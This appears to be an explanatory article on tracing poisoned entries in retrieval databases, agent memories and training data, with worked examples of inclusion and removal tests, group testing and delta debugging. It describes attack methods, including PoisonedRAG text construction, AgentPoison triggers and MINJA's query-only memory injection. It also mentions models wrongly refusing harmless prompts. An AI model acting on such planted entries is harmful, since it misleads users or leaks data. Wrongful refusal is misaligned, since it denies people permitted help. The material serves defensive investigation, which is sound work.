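# Locating poisoned entries in stored memories and training data

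## What it means to locate a poisoned entry

The behaviour of many AI systems depends partly on a collection of text that outsiders can add to. This collection, or *store*, may be a database of documents that a chatbot consults, the notes that an AI agent keeps from past work, or the examples on which developers train a model. Each item in a store is an *entry*. Data poisoning means planting or altering entries so that the system misbehaves, and a *poisoned entry* is one that somebody planted or altered for that purpose. Locating poisoned entries means finding which entries caused misbehaviour that someone has already seen, normally in order to delete them.

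Suppose a user asks a question-answering service who runs OpenAI, and the service replies "Tim Cook". *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to illustrate an attack on the database behind such a service. The sample planted text is a short, fluent paragraph saying that Cook joined OpenAI as chief executive in 2024. In one test, the researchers added five texts for each targeted question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts from Wikipedia. The service then gave the attacker's answer to 88% to 97% of those questions, depending on the language model. If the operator of a database that size receives a complaint about the Tim Cook answer, they have to find five paragraphs among 2.7 million, and those paragraphs make a false claim in ordinary English, without any code or garbled characters.

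The complaint gives the operator a *failure event*, which consists of a recorded input, the bad output it produced and, if the service keeps logs, the entries the model read before producing that output. The operator can also *replay* the event by running the system again on the same input with a changed set of entries. Nearly every method of locating poison is a way to choose which replays to run or to estimate their results without running them.

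### Three kinds of store

The Tim Cook service uses retrieval-augmented generation, which combines a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It embeds each question too, and copies the few texts with the most similar embeddings into the model's prompt. Zou and colleagues use the closest five by default. The model writes its answer from the question and those five texts, so an entry outside the top five cannot influence that answer.

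An agent's memory works in much the same way, except that the system writes the entries itself. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, often with tools such as a browser or a code runner. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, models the memory as a store that the agent updates when a session ends and reads before the next one. The update may extract facts, link them or merge them with older ones, so the harmful record need not be a copy of anything the attacker typed. It may also be a bad procedure rather than a false fact. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) exploit agents' tendency to imitate their own past successes. They plant records of "successful" work in which the agent skipped tests or ran scripts from a remote server, and the agent repeats the procedure on similar jobs.

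A memory entry can cause harm only if the system stores it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these steps separately, using documents that trick an assistant into remembering something false about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Once an assistant had retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations across models. By then the document that planted the memory was no longer in the conversation, which makes these failures hard to investigate from the transcript alone.

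Training data affects a model's behaviour through its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output. Each training example adjusts the weights slightly, and after training the model no longer uses the examples. By contrast, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that memory records act only as demonstrations in the prompt at the moment of use. Deleting a memory record therefore takes effect on the next request, while deleting a training example from the file leaves the trained weights unchanged.

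That difference determines how much computation a test takes. With a database or a memory, the investigator leaves an entry out of the prompt and runs the model once more. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) timed this in *TracLLM*, using a model with 8 billion parameters on a server with four data-centre graphics processors. With 50 retrieved texts in the prompt, leaving out each in turn took 32.5 seconds, or about two-thirds of a second per text. When the prompt held a story of some 18,000 words, cut into 100-word passages, the time rose to roughly two and a half seconds per passage. With a training set, the investigator has to retrain the model without the example, or approximate that retraining, to find out what the model would have done.

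### Three attacks that recur in the experiments

Researchers who test methods of locating poison need poison to find, and three published attacks supply much of it. They leave different traces.

PoisonedRAG is the attack on the Tim Cook database. A planted text works only if the retriever selects it for the target question and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues build each text from two pieces, one for each condition. The attacker has a language model write a false paragraph to produce the answer, then pastes the target question in front of it to get the text retrieved, because no other text resembles the question more closely. On the Wikipedia database, the question alone was retrieved every time but produced the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. The false paragraph alone produced it in 69%, and the complete text in 97%.

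To meet the second condition, Zou and colleagues test each paragraph by giving it to a model as the only context, and rewrite it if the model does not produce the false answer. Each of the five texts is therefore meant to produce the false answer by itself, so if an investigator deletes one, the other four can still produce it.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) plants entries that take effect only when a request contains a trigger, which is a short phrase. The attacker searches for a phrase that moves any request containing it into a tight region of the embedding space, far from ordinary requests and close to the planted entries. Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the retriever selected planted entries for 82% of triggered requests and the attack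 succeeded end to end in 63%, while performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. An investigator who replays such a failure has to keep the request's original wording, because without the trigger the agent behaves normally and there is no failure to trace.

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs no access to the memory store. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. To divert requests about patient A to the records of patient B, the attacker asks a routine question about A and adds a note that A's data is now stored under B. The agent follows the note in its reasoning, and the exchange is saved to memory as a past success. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the note each time until only the routine question remains, still paired with reasoning that replaces A with B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent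 retrieves these records as examples and follows them. Across three agents, the attacker got such records into memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack then succeeded in 76.8%. Because the agent wrote all the records, a log of who wrote each one is little help unless it also identifies the user behind each session. Shortening the note in stages also leaves several similar records in memory, any of which may be enough to mislead the agent.

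### Causes, culprits and screening

Most defences against these attacks try to stop a bad entry from getting into the store, or from getting from the store into the prompt. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) ask instead what to do once the harm has happened. They note that filters and validators reduce the influence of suspicious memories but do not identify the memories responsible for an observed failure.

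An investigator has an easier task than a screener in one respect, because the investigator already knows the question and the wrong answer the model gave. A screener who sees a paragraph about Tim Cook has to judge it without knowing which question it targets, while an investigator can check whether it leads the model to give that wrong answer. But an investigation can't start until somebody notices the failure. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that users report wrong answers through a feedback button, and a patient who receives the wrong prescription may not know there is anything to report. An investigation also covers only the failure that prompted it. If an attacker planted five texts for each of ten questions, finding all five behind one complaint still leaves forty-five in place.

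Finding the entry that caused a failure does not show whether anyone planted it to mislead a machine. Google's AI search summaries once advised a user to put glue in pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. Wang and colleagues use this case as a test. The source was a joke comment on Reddit that had ended up in the model's context, and nobody had planted it to mislead a machine. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain, by contrast, meant to fool the machines when he put a page on his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, this took him about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then presented him as a skilled hot-dog eater. A replay would not distinguish the two cases, because in both the silly answer would appear only when the page was in the prompt.

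Intent also comes in degrees. In February 2026 Microsoft reported 50 prompts, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links, that told assistants to remember some company as a trusted source. They came from 31 real businesses, not hackers. Whether to call the resulting memories poison is a matter of policy, and an operator deciding this needs evidence from outside the model, such as who wrote the entry, when, and how it arrived. Srivastava and He remark, however, that existing agent memory systems rarely track where a record came from.

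Some failures are not caused by a poisoned entry. The model may have learned something false in training, or reasoned badly from sound material. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) concerns failures in teams of agents that come from faulty reasoning or poor coordination, and distinguishes them from failures caused by planted data. Zhang and colleagues propose a simple check for wrong answers from a database, which is to delete the suspected entries and ask again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it. This conclusion can be wrong if the search for suspects missed a planted text. If the search found four of five, for example, the fifth can produce the same wrong answer, and the check will wrongly indicate that the database was not poisoned.

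### Inclusion tests and removal tests

An *inclusion test* replays the failure event with only a chosen group of entries, G, available and checks whether the failure appears. A *removal test* replays it with every entry except those in G and checks whether the failure disappears. Let S be the whole store, and let F(G) equal 1 if the failure appears with only G available, and 0 otherwise. The inclusion test then checks whether F(G) = 1, and the removal test checks whether F(S \ G) = 0, where S \ G is the store without G. A positive inclusion test shows that G is enough to cause the failure, provided the model does not also fail with an empty store. A positive removal test shows that the other entries are not enough to cause it on their own.

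The two tests can give opposite results for the same entry. For example, a store might have eight entries, with entries 3 and 6 poisoned. These two are *redundant poison* if either alone is enough to cause the failure, and *joint poison* if the failure occurs only when both are present.

| Entries available in the replay | Redundant: 3 or 6 is enough | Joint: 3 and 6 both needed |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | Failure | Failure |
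| 1–4 only | Failure | No failure |
| 5–8 only | Failure | No failure |
| 3 only | Failure | No failure |
| 6 only | Failure | No failure |
| 3 and 6 only | Failure | Failure |
| All but 3 | Failure | No failure |
| All but 6 | Failure | No failure |
| All but 3 and 6 | No failure | No failure |

When entries 3 and 6 are redundant, an investigator who removes the eight entries one at a time sees the failure every time and could easily conclude that the store is clean. Testing each entry alone exposes both 3 and 6. When the poison is joint, removing either 3 or 6 stops the failure, but no single entry reproduces it. Neither half of the store reproduces it either, because 3 and 6 are in different halves. If the joint entries had been 3 and 4, the first half would have reproduced the failure.

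Wang and colleagues define the same two patterns in terms from game theory. Redundant causes form an "existence game", in which F(G) = 1 exactly when G contains at least one of the causes, and joint causes form a "unanimity game", in which F(G) = 1 exactly when G contains all of them. Their experiments show that the difference matters in practice. They planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question in the Wikipedia database, gave the model 50 retrieved texts, and used each method to pick the five most suspicious, ranking texts by how likely the model was to produce the wrong answer. Of the texts picked by single inclusion, 87% were planted, compared with 24% for single removal and about 10% expected from picking five at random.

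They also built a joint attack that uses two planted texts. One contains the true answer followed by a false one attributed to an entertainment magazine, and the other contains an instruction to follow the magazine. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini on 75% of questions, and single inclusion tests identified only 36% of the planted texts.

Innocent entries can appear in either pattern. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text is an injected command to answer with a certain date, and another is a plain announcement of the same date. Either text alone is enough to produce that answer, so an inclusion test flags both. When entries cause an answer only in combination, one may be a planted instruction and another a genuine fact that the instruction relies on.

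An attacker can also combine patterns. Suppose the failure needs entry 3 together with either 6 or 7. Including entries one at a time reveals none of them, and removing entries one at a time reveals 3 but not 6 or 7.

Testing eight entries one at a time in both directions takes sixteen replays. At two-thirds of a second per replay, removing each entry in the whole Wikipedia database one at a time would take about twenty days, and would find nothing if the poisoned entries were redundant. These limits motivate testing entries in groups and using the retriever to shorten the list of candidates before testing.

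### Scoring an accusation

A method for locating poison flags some entries as poisoned, and researchers score it by comparing those entries with the ones they planted. *Precision* is the share of flagged entries that are poisoned. *Recall* is the share of poisoned entries that are flagged. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean entries that are flagged. In the eight-entry store, entries 3 and 6 are poisoned and the other six are clean, so five possible sets of flagged entries score as follows.

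| Accused entries | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | After deletion, if redundant | After deletion, if joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Failure stops | Failure stops |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | Failure persists | Failure stops |
| 3, 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | Failure persists | Failure stops |
| 3, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.17 | Failure stops | Failure stops |
| All eight | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Failure stops | Failure stops |

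The operator cares most about the last two columns, which precision and recall do not determine. Accusing entry 3 alone gives the same precision and recall under either pattern, but removing it stops the attack under one and does nothing under the other. Researchers summarise these columns over many attacked inputs as the *attack success rate* after removal, which is the share of those inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour still occurs once the accused entries are gone. For the single event in the table, it is either 0% or 100%. The measure is easy to satisfy by itself, since emptying the store brings it to zero in this example. It also needs a baseline, because a model sometimes gives the attacker's answer without any attack. In one test on the Wikipedia database, Wang and colleagues found a success rate of 50% before deletion, 7% after it, and 5% with no attack, so deletion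 removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

A false positive rate that is acceptable in a small store can be too high in a large one. At a rate of 1%, removing five poisoned texts from among 2,681,468 clean ones means also deleting about 26,800 clean texts. The important figure here is the *contamination ratio*, the share of a store's entries that are poisoned. It was 15–20% in the main experiments of Tan and colleagues, below 0.1% in those of Chen and colleagues, and about 0.0002% for a single question in the Wikipedia database.

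## Making the failure repeatable and tracing it to the store

Inclusion and removal tests are useful only if the investigator can make the original failure happen again. Before running them, the investigator records the failure event, freezes a copy of the store, reproduces the failure, decides what will count as a failure in later replays, and checks that the store is the cause.

### Recording the event

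*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a tracing system called RAGCharacter, whose logging pass is a good model for what to record. While the service runs normally, the pass saves the ranked list of retrieved texts with their identifiers, the subset that went into the prompt, the full prompt, the output, and the character positions where each text starts and ends in the prompt. This logging needs no extra model calls. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the service answers "Sydney" because one of three texts in the prompt is a planted note giving that answer. An investigator can use the saved positions to blank out the note in the saved prompt and run the model again without touching the database. RAGCharacter's second pass uses such replays to narrow the cause down to a phrase.

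A full record also includes the model version, the sampling settings and, for an agent, its use of tools.

| Item to log | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Input, word for word | A trigger phrase may be lost, and the failure with it |
| Output | Replays have no target for comparison |
| Identifiers and ranks of retrieved entries | The investigator has to guess what the model read |
| Exact prompt text, with positions | The investigator cannot cut out one entry and keep the rest the same |
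| Model version | Replays may run on a different model |
| Temperature, seed and other sampling settings | Replays may fail at a different rate |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Nobody can tell what an agent read or saved |

An agent may call its model dozens of times in one task, so a single record per task is too coarse. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a "replay bundle" that holds every exchange with a model or tool, the order and dependencies of those exchanges, and the runtime configuration. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses the term "invocation-level logging" for records made at each model call or tool use, excluding records of whole runs or of messages between agents.

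If the service did not log the retrieved entries, the investigator can run the retriever again on the saved input, as Tan and colleagues do when necessary. This gives the entries the retriever would choose today. If anyone has added, edited or deleted entries since the failure, or the operator has changed the embedding model, the retriever may no longer return the entry that caused the failure. Tan and colleagues warn that without retrieval logs their method may attribute failures to the wrong memories. If the failure recurs with the reconstructed prompt, the newly retrieved entries are enough to cause it, but they may not be the ones that caused it the first time.

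### Freezing the store

The copy should include the embeddings and the retriever's settings as well as the texts, because a change in any of them can change what the retriever selects. Tan and colleagues examine all their failure events against the same unchanged memory and delete entries only at the end. Deleting entries after each event would make the results for later events depend on the order of the events.

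Agents make this harder because a replay can write to memory. In one session of a 2026 experiment on email agents, the researchers put a malicious rule in the prompt but not in memory. The agent saved the rule to memory and then read it back. Anyone inspecting the memory afterwards would have found a poisoned record that the session itself had created. Restoring the frozen copy before each replay keeps such records from carrying over into the next one.

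A replay also repeats whatever the agent did. One of the attacks that Tan and colleagues study ends with the agent buying a product, and with real tools the agent would buy it again in every replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses simulated tools for this kind of replay and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

### How many runs are enough

The investigator now replays the event several times with nothing changed. A language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can fail on one run and not on the next. Suppose a poisoned entry produces the bad output on 70% of runs. A single inclusion test then misses it 30% of the time. If the runs are independent, four tests all miss it with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. In general, if an entry produces the bad output with probability p, n independent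 tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Entry works on | Missed by one test | Missed by all four tests | Tests needed to miss at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of runs | 10% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 70% of runs | 30% | 0.8% | 4 |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 6% | 7 |
| 30% of runs | 70% | 24% | 13 |

Removal tests err in the opposite direction. If the failure occurs on 70% of runs, removing a harmless entry will seem to stop it in 30% of single-run tests. Four clean runs in a row would again happen by chance only 0.8% of the time.

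These figures depend on the failure rate, and a handful of replays gives only a rough estimate of it. If 14 of 20 replays fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%. If the true rate is 48%, four inclusion tests would all miss the entry about 7% of the time.

The model may also give the bad output occasionally without any poison. If it does so on 5% of runs, a harmless entry will fail at least one of four inclusion tests about 19% of the time. Requiring two failures out of four reduces that chance to 1.4% but raises the chance of missing the 70% entry to 8%. A search that uses many such tests can go wrong at any of them.

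### Fixed decoding

Investigators can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most probable token every time. On a hosted service, outputs can still differ between runs. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order gives slightly different totals, and when two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick the other one. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this because the seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

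*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs and found that they varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all near 0 or 1. A short answer that the model gives with near certainty should therefore be easy to reproduce, while a long chain of agent actions can diverge at many points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

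The hosted system can also change. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" that helps users track such changes, and the email-agent experiment recorded three fingerprints in 324 sessions under one model name. Shah found that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. For hosted models, he reports the share of replays that match the original action.

Some software avoids the problem by replaying saved responses. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) returns the recorded response whenever a request matches one in the log, without calling the model. This reconstructs the original run perfectly, but it can't show what would have happened without entry 3, because removing that entry changes the prompt and the log has no response to the new one.

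Repeatable runs may not reflect normal use. Suppose the bad answer has a probability of 45% without entry 3 and 55% with it, and the right answer takes the remainder. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly without the entry and always fails with it, so entry 3 looks like the whole cause. With ordinary sampling, removing the entry would only reduce the bad answer from 55% of runs to 45%. Repeating the temperature-zero test would not reveal this, because the runs are not independent and four identical answers provide little more evidence than one. It is reasonable to search with fixed decoding, which takes less compute, and then repeat the decisive tests many times with the service's own settings.

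### Judging each replay

Every replay needs a yes-or-no verdict, and the investigator should decide what counts as a failure before testing. Tan and colleagues use rules that a program can check. In their question-answering task, a failure is an answer of E, F, G or H, labels that the attack introduces. In their shopping task, a failure occurs when the request concerns the targeted product category and the agent reaches the attacker's product and clicks "Buy Now".

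Free text is harder to judge by rule. A search for "Tim Cook" would also catch the sentence "Tim Cook does not run OpenAI". Many researchers therefore ask a second language model to judge the output, and that model makes mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these mistakes distort a measured rate. In terms of failures, let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and q₀ the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The judge will then report, on average, a failure rate of

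p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true rate of 70% appears as 72%, and a true rate of zero appears as 30%. An investigator who removed the only poisoned entry would still see failures in almost a third of replays and might go on looking for a second one. If q₁ and q₀ are known, solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee and colleagues estimate q₁ and q₀ from outputs that people have also labelled. In one of their examples with these error rates, they need about 200 labelled outputs to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. For a single complaint with forty replays, having a person read all forty is quicker.

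The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate in both conditions being compared. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge is three percentage points worse at recognising successes in one condition, which makes a real gain of 2 points appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Removing an entry often changes the wording of the answer, so the judge's accuracy could also differ between conditions in a removal test, but an error of this size would not hide a drop from 70% to zero.

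Judges can also repeat a mistake. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examined a judge that checked answers against a list of 130 items, and five of the items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. If a failure depends on an item like those, running more replays will not average the error away. Shah prefers rule-based verdicts for any result that people need to trust.

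### Ruling out causes outside the store

The investigator can now replay the event with no entries supplied. If the failure continues at its usual rate, the store is not needed to produce it, and the cause probably lies in the model, the instructions or the user's own message. If the failure disappears, it depended on something in the store. A drop in the failure rate from 70% to 30% suggests that the model was already prone to the bad answer and the entries made it more likely.

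Testing a model with no stored entries in the prompt can be misleading. A model instructed to answer only from the supplied texts may reply that it does not know, even if it would give the bad answer when supplied with harmless texts. In that case, unrelated clean entries of similar length are a better control. For a training set, the nearest equivalent is to test a copy of the model from before that training, if one exists.

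This test also helps when the deletion check of Zhang and colleagues mistakes a missed poisoned text for the model's own error. If the model still gives the wrong answer after the suspects are deleted, but not when it receives no entries, something still in the store is contributing to that answer.

### When retrieval leaves no record

An agent's log may point to the cause of a failure if it records which memory the agent retrieved just before it misbehaved. The 2026 experiment on email agents tested when such a record exists. The researchers used a malicious rule that made the agent send mail to an outside address, and varied where they put it. They ran 108 sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of three arms.

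| Location of the rule | Sessions | Attack succeeded | Sessions in which the agent read the planted rule from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 108 | 33.3% | 108 |
| Memory and prompt | 108 | 41.7% | 108 |
| Prompt only | 108 | 41.7% | 0 |

GPT-4.1 gave the same retrieval counts in another 324 sessions. In some of them it issued several tool calls at once, so the log does not show whether it read the rule before acting on it. Every request also told the agent to consult its memory, so the 108 out of 108 result may not hold for ordinary requests.

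The attack worked as often when the rule was only in the prompt as when it was in both the prompt and memory, but the prompt-only sessions had no retrieval of the rule in their logs. In ten of those sessions, the agent retrieved only harmless facts from memory, so an investigator who blamed the last memory retrieved would have deleted a harmless entry.

The same gap can appear when the poison does come from a store. In many systems the surrounding software picks similar past records and pastes them into the prompt, without the agent calling a search tool. MINJA's planted records reach the model this way. The researchers built a version of that attack for GPT-4.1. All 80 successful attacks left a logged read of the poisoned record when the agent had to search for past cases with a tool, but none of 141 did when the software pasted the record in. This follows from the design, because a log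 of tool calls cannot contain the software's own retrieval. The agent could still have saved the pasted record and read it back with a tool, but it never did so in those 141 attacks, which came from only nine distinct set-ups. The remedy is to log the finished prompt and the identifier of every record in it, as RAGCharacter does.

### Deleting from the prompt and deleting from the store

An investigator can run a removal test by cutting an entry out of the logged prompt and leaving everything else unchanged, or by deleting it from the store and running the retriever again. In the second case, the retriever replaces it with the next-ranked entry.

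Suppose the retriever supplies the five top-ranked texts, and only the first is poisoned. The sixth-ranked text is also poisoned, and either one is enough to cause the failure. Cutting the first text from the prompt leaves four clean texts, and the failure stops. Deleting it from the store brings the sixth text into the prompt, and the failure continues. An investigator who ran only the prompt test would delete the first text and wrongly believe the service was fixed, while one who ran only the store test might wrongly conclude that the first text was harmless.

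Replacement can also make a clean entry look responsible for the failure. If the sixth text states the right answer clearly, deleting any of the clean texts above it may stop the failure. Cui and Liu describe a related problem with editing part of an entry. The edit changes the entry's embedding and perhaps its rank, so the failure may stop because retrieval changed. They avoid both problems by replaying only the logged prompt. Tan and colleagues do the same when they have the identifiers of the retrieved memories, and otherwise run retrieval again after each removal.

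The prompt test shows what caused the recorded output, and the store test shows whether the service would still fail after the deletion. The two tests differ most when an attacker plants more texts than the retriever returns. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 40 poisoned texts per question, with five retrieved at a time. If all 40 outrank the clean texts, deleting the first five only brings in five more, and the prompt contains poison until all 40 are gone. Their method therefore retrieves again after each round of deletions and stops only when it has classified five texts as clean.

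## Splitting the store in half again and again

Removing the entries in the Wikipedia database one at a time would take about twenty days. If the investigator instead tests half the database, keeps the half that causes the failure and repeats the process, 22 replays lead to a single entry, in about 15 seconds at the same speed. Mathematicians call this search group testing. As Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett recount in *Group Testing* (2026), it began in the 1940s, when the US army was screening conscripts for syphilis. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many soldiers and testing the mixture, because one negative result would clear them all.

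### The procedure

The search starts from a frozen store that reproduces the failure.

1. Take every entry in the store as a candidate.
2. Run an inclusion test on half of the candidates.
3. If the failure appears, keep that half. If it does not, keep the other half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one candidate is left.
5. Remove that entry from the store and replay the event with everything else. If the failure persists, start again at step 1 with the smaller store. If it stops, end the search.

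Step 3 sometimes keeps a half that nobody has tested. All the candidates together caused the failure and the first half alone did not, so the investigator infers that the cause is in the second half. The inference is sound if each poisoned entry can cause the failure by itself.

In the eight-entry store, either entry 3 or entry 6 is enough to cause the failure. The investigator reproduces the failure with entries 1–4, but not with entries 1–2, and then reproduces it with entry 3 alone. The failure persists after the investigator removes entry 3, and a second search finds entry 6.

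### How many tests it takes

In a store of 1,024 entries, an investigator can find one poisoned entry in ten tests, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. If there are three poisoned entries, each enough to cause the bad behavior by itself, the investigator runs three searches of ten tests each and three rechecks, for a total of 33 tests. Testing the entries one at a time would take 1,024 tests.

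No procedure built on yes-or-no tests could do much better. There are 178,433,024 ways to choose three entries from 1,024, and each has to produce a different series of results. T tests can produce at most 2ᵀ different series, so T must be at least log₂(178,433,024), or about 27.4, and the procedure needs at least 28 tests. If all triples were equally likely, no procedure with only 27 tests could identify the right three more than 75% of the time, according to a bound from Aldridge and colleagues.

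For k poisoned entries in a store of n, repeated halving takes about k log₂ n tests plus a term proportional to k. When poison is plentiful, many of these tests are uninformative because half of the store will almost certainly contain some. Hwang's generalised binary splitting algorithm avoids most of these uninformative tests. In the simplified version that Aldridge and colleagues describe, the investigator divides the store into k groups and searches each group until it no longer reproduces the failure. This needs about k log₂(n/k) tests plus a term proportional to k, which is close to the information bound.

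| Poisoned entries among 1,024 | Halving the whole store each time | Dividing into k groups first | Information bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 33 | 28 |
| 10 | 110 | 90 | 79 |
| 32 | 352 | 224 | 202 |

The two middle columns give the worst case. Dividing the store into k groups requires guessing k, which halving the whole store avoids. Neither method helps much when the store is heavily poisoned. If one entry in five is poisoned, as in some of the experiments by Tan and colleagues, each group has five entries and can take five tests, as many as testing each entry individually. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no method guaranteed to find every poisoned entry can beat individual testing once the poisoned share reaches 36.9%.

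### Joint poison and delta debugging

Plain halving can delete harmless entries when two entries cause the failure only together. Suppose the pair is entries 3 and 6 in a store of eight. Entries 1–4 do not reproduce the failure, so the investigator keeps 5–8, then 7–8, then 8, and deletes entry 8, which is harmless. The failure persists, and the next two searches delete 7, also harmless, and then 6, which stops the failure. In a store of 1,024 with the pair at positions 3 and 600, the same procedure would delete 424 harmless entries before it reached one of the pair.

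One extra inclusion test on the last candidate prevents this. If entry 8 does not cause the failure by itself, the inference in step 3 was wrong, and the investigator needs a method that can keep entries from different halves together.

Delta debugging is such a method. Software engineers use it to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes its standard form, the *ddmin* algorithm, which works on a store as follows.

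1. Split the candidates into two parts.
2. Run an inclusion test on each part. If one reproduces the failure, keep only that part and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and replay with the rest, which is called the part's complement. If a complement reproduces the failure, discard the part left out and return to step 2 with the others.
4. If no complement reproduces the failure, split the candidates into twice as many parts, or into single entries if there are too few for that, and return to step 2.
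5. Stop when every part is a single entry and no complement reproduces the failure.

With 3 and 6 as joint poison, the search runs like this, leaving out any replay whose result the investigator already has.

| Candidates | Parts | New replays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2 | 1–4; 5–8 | No failure, so split further |
| 1–8 | 4 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8; all but 1–2 | The last one fails, so discard 1–2 |
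| 3–8 | 3 | All but 5–6; all but 7–8 | The last one fails, so discard 7–8 |
| 3–6 | 4 | 3; 4; 5; 6; all but 3; all but 4 | The last one fails, so discard 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | All but 5 | Failure, so discard 5 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | None | Stop |

This takes 16 replays, the same number as testing eight entries singly in both directions. Splitting saves replays in larger stores. With 1,024 entries and the pair in different halves, the same rules need between 56 and 74 replays, while single tests in both directions need 2,048.

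An older version, from *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999), is faster on this example. When neither half causes the failure alone, it searches each half in turn while keeping all of the other in place. It finds changes 3 and 6 out of eight in seven tests. However, Zeller's guarantee of a minimal result assumes that the failure has only one cause. Suppose that either of two pairs can cause it, 1 with 6 or 2 with 5. The search through the first half can then return 1 and the search through the second half can return 5, but these two changes don't cause the failure together. *ddmin* avoids this error because it keeps only groups that failed when tested.

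### What the result guarantees

*ddmin* returns a "1-minimal" set, meaning that removing any single entry from it stops the failure. It need not be the smallest set that causes the failure. If entries 1 and 2 work together and entry 7 works alone, *ddmin* tests entries 1–4 first, the failure occurs, and it narrows those four to 1 and 2 without ever testing 7.

For the same reason, it returns only one of several redundant causes. If entries 3 and 6 can each cause the failure alone, it keeps entries 1–4 after the first test and discards the other half, which contains 6. In Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the 2002 paper, a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser contained several drop-down menus, and the algorithm reduced its 896 lines to one line with one menu. The remedy is to remove the cause already found and run the algorithm again on the rest.

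Rerunning can still miss part of an attack. Suppose the failure needs entry 3 together with either 6 or 7. If *ddmin* leaves parts out in the order used above, it returns 3 and 7, and removing both stops the failure. But entry 6 stays in the store and can cause the failure again if the attacker replants entry 3. To find entry 6, the investigator has to put 3 back and search with only 7 removed.

The number of tests varies widely. If one entry can cause the failure by itself and every group containing it fails, *ddmin* needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or 20 for 1,024 entries. The worst case is n² + 3n, or more than a million for the same store. In Zeller's experiments, the Mozilla page took 57 tests. A program called FLEX was much harder because it crashed only on long unbroken runs of characters. *ddmin* cut a million random characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then needed over 10,000 more tests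 to remove one more character. By analogy, a store with a few poisoned entries should be quick to search, but the search should be slow if the failure depends on hundreds of entries acting together.

The search can also end at a different failure from the one it started with. Zeller first accepted any crash as a failure, and the algorithm reduced one input to a few characters that crashed the program in a different place. When he required the crash to happen in the original place, more than fifty characters remained. *SEDCoT* (2026), a system for translating old business software, postpones delta debugging to its last round of repairs because of this risk. In the Tim Cook case, a small group of entries might lead the model to name some other wrong person, so the investigator should count only the answer "Tim Cook" as a failure.

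### Delta debugging on prompts

Several recent projects have applied delta debugging to language models, which behave less regularly than compilers. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that make a model refuse a harmless request. They split each prompt into sentences and then words, and used a second model to judge whether the answer was a refusal. In "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the search isolated "kill", and the model answered when "terminate" replaced it. Rewriting only the words the search found reduced wrongful refusals by an average of 69% across the benchmarks they tested, which is good evidence that those words mattered.

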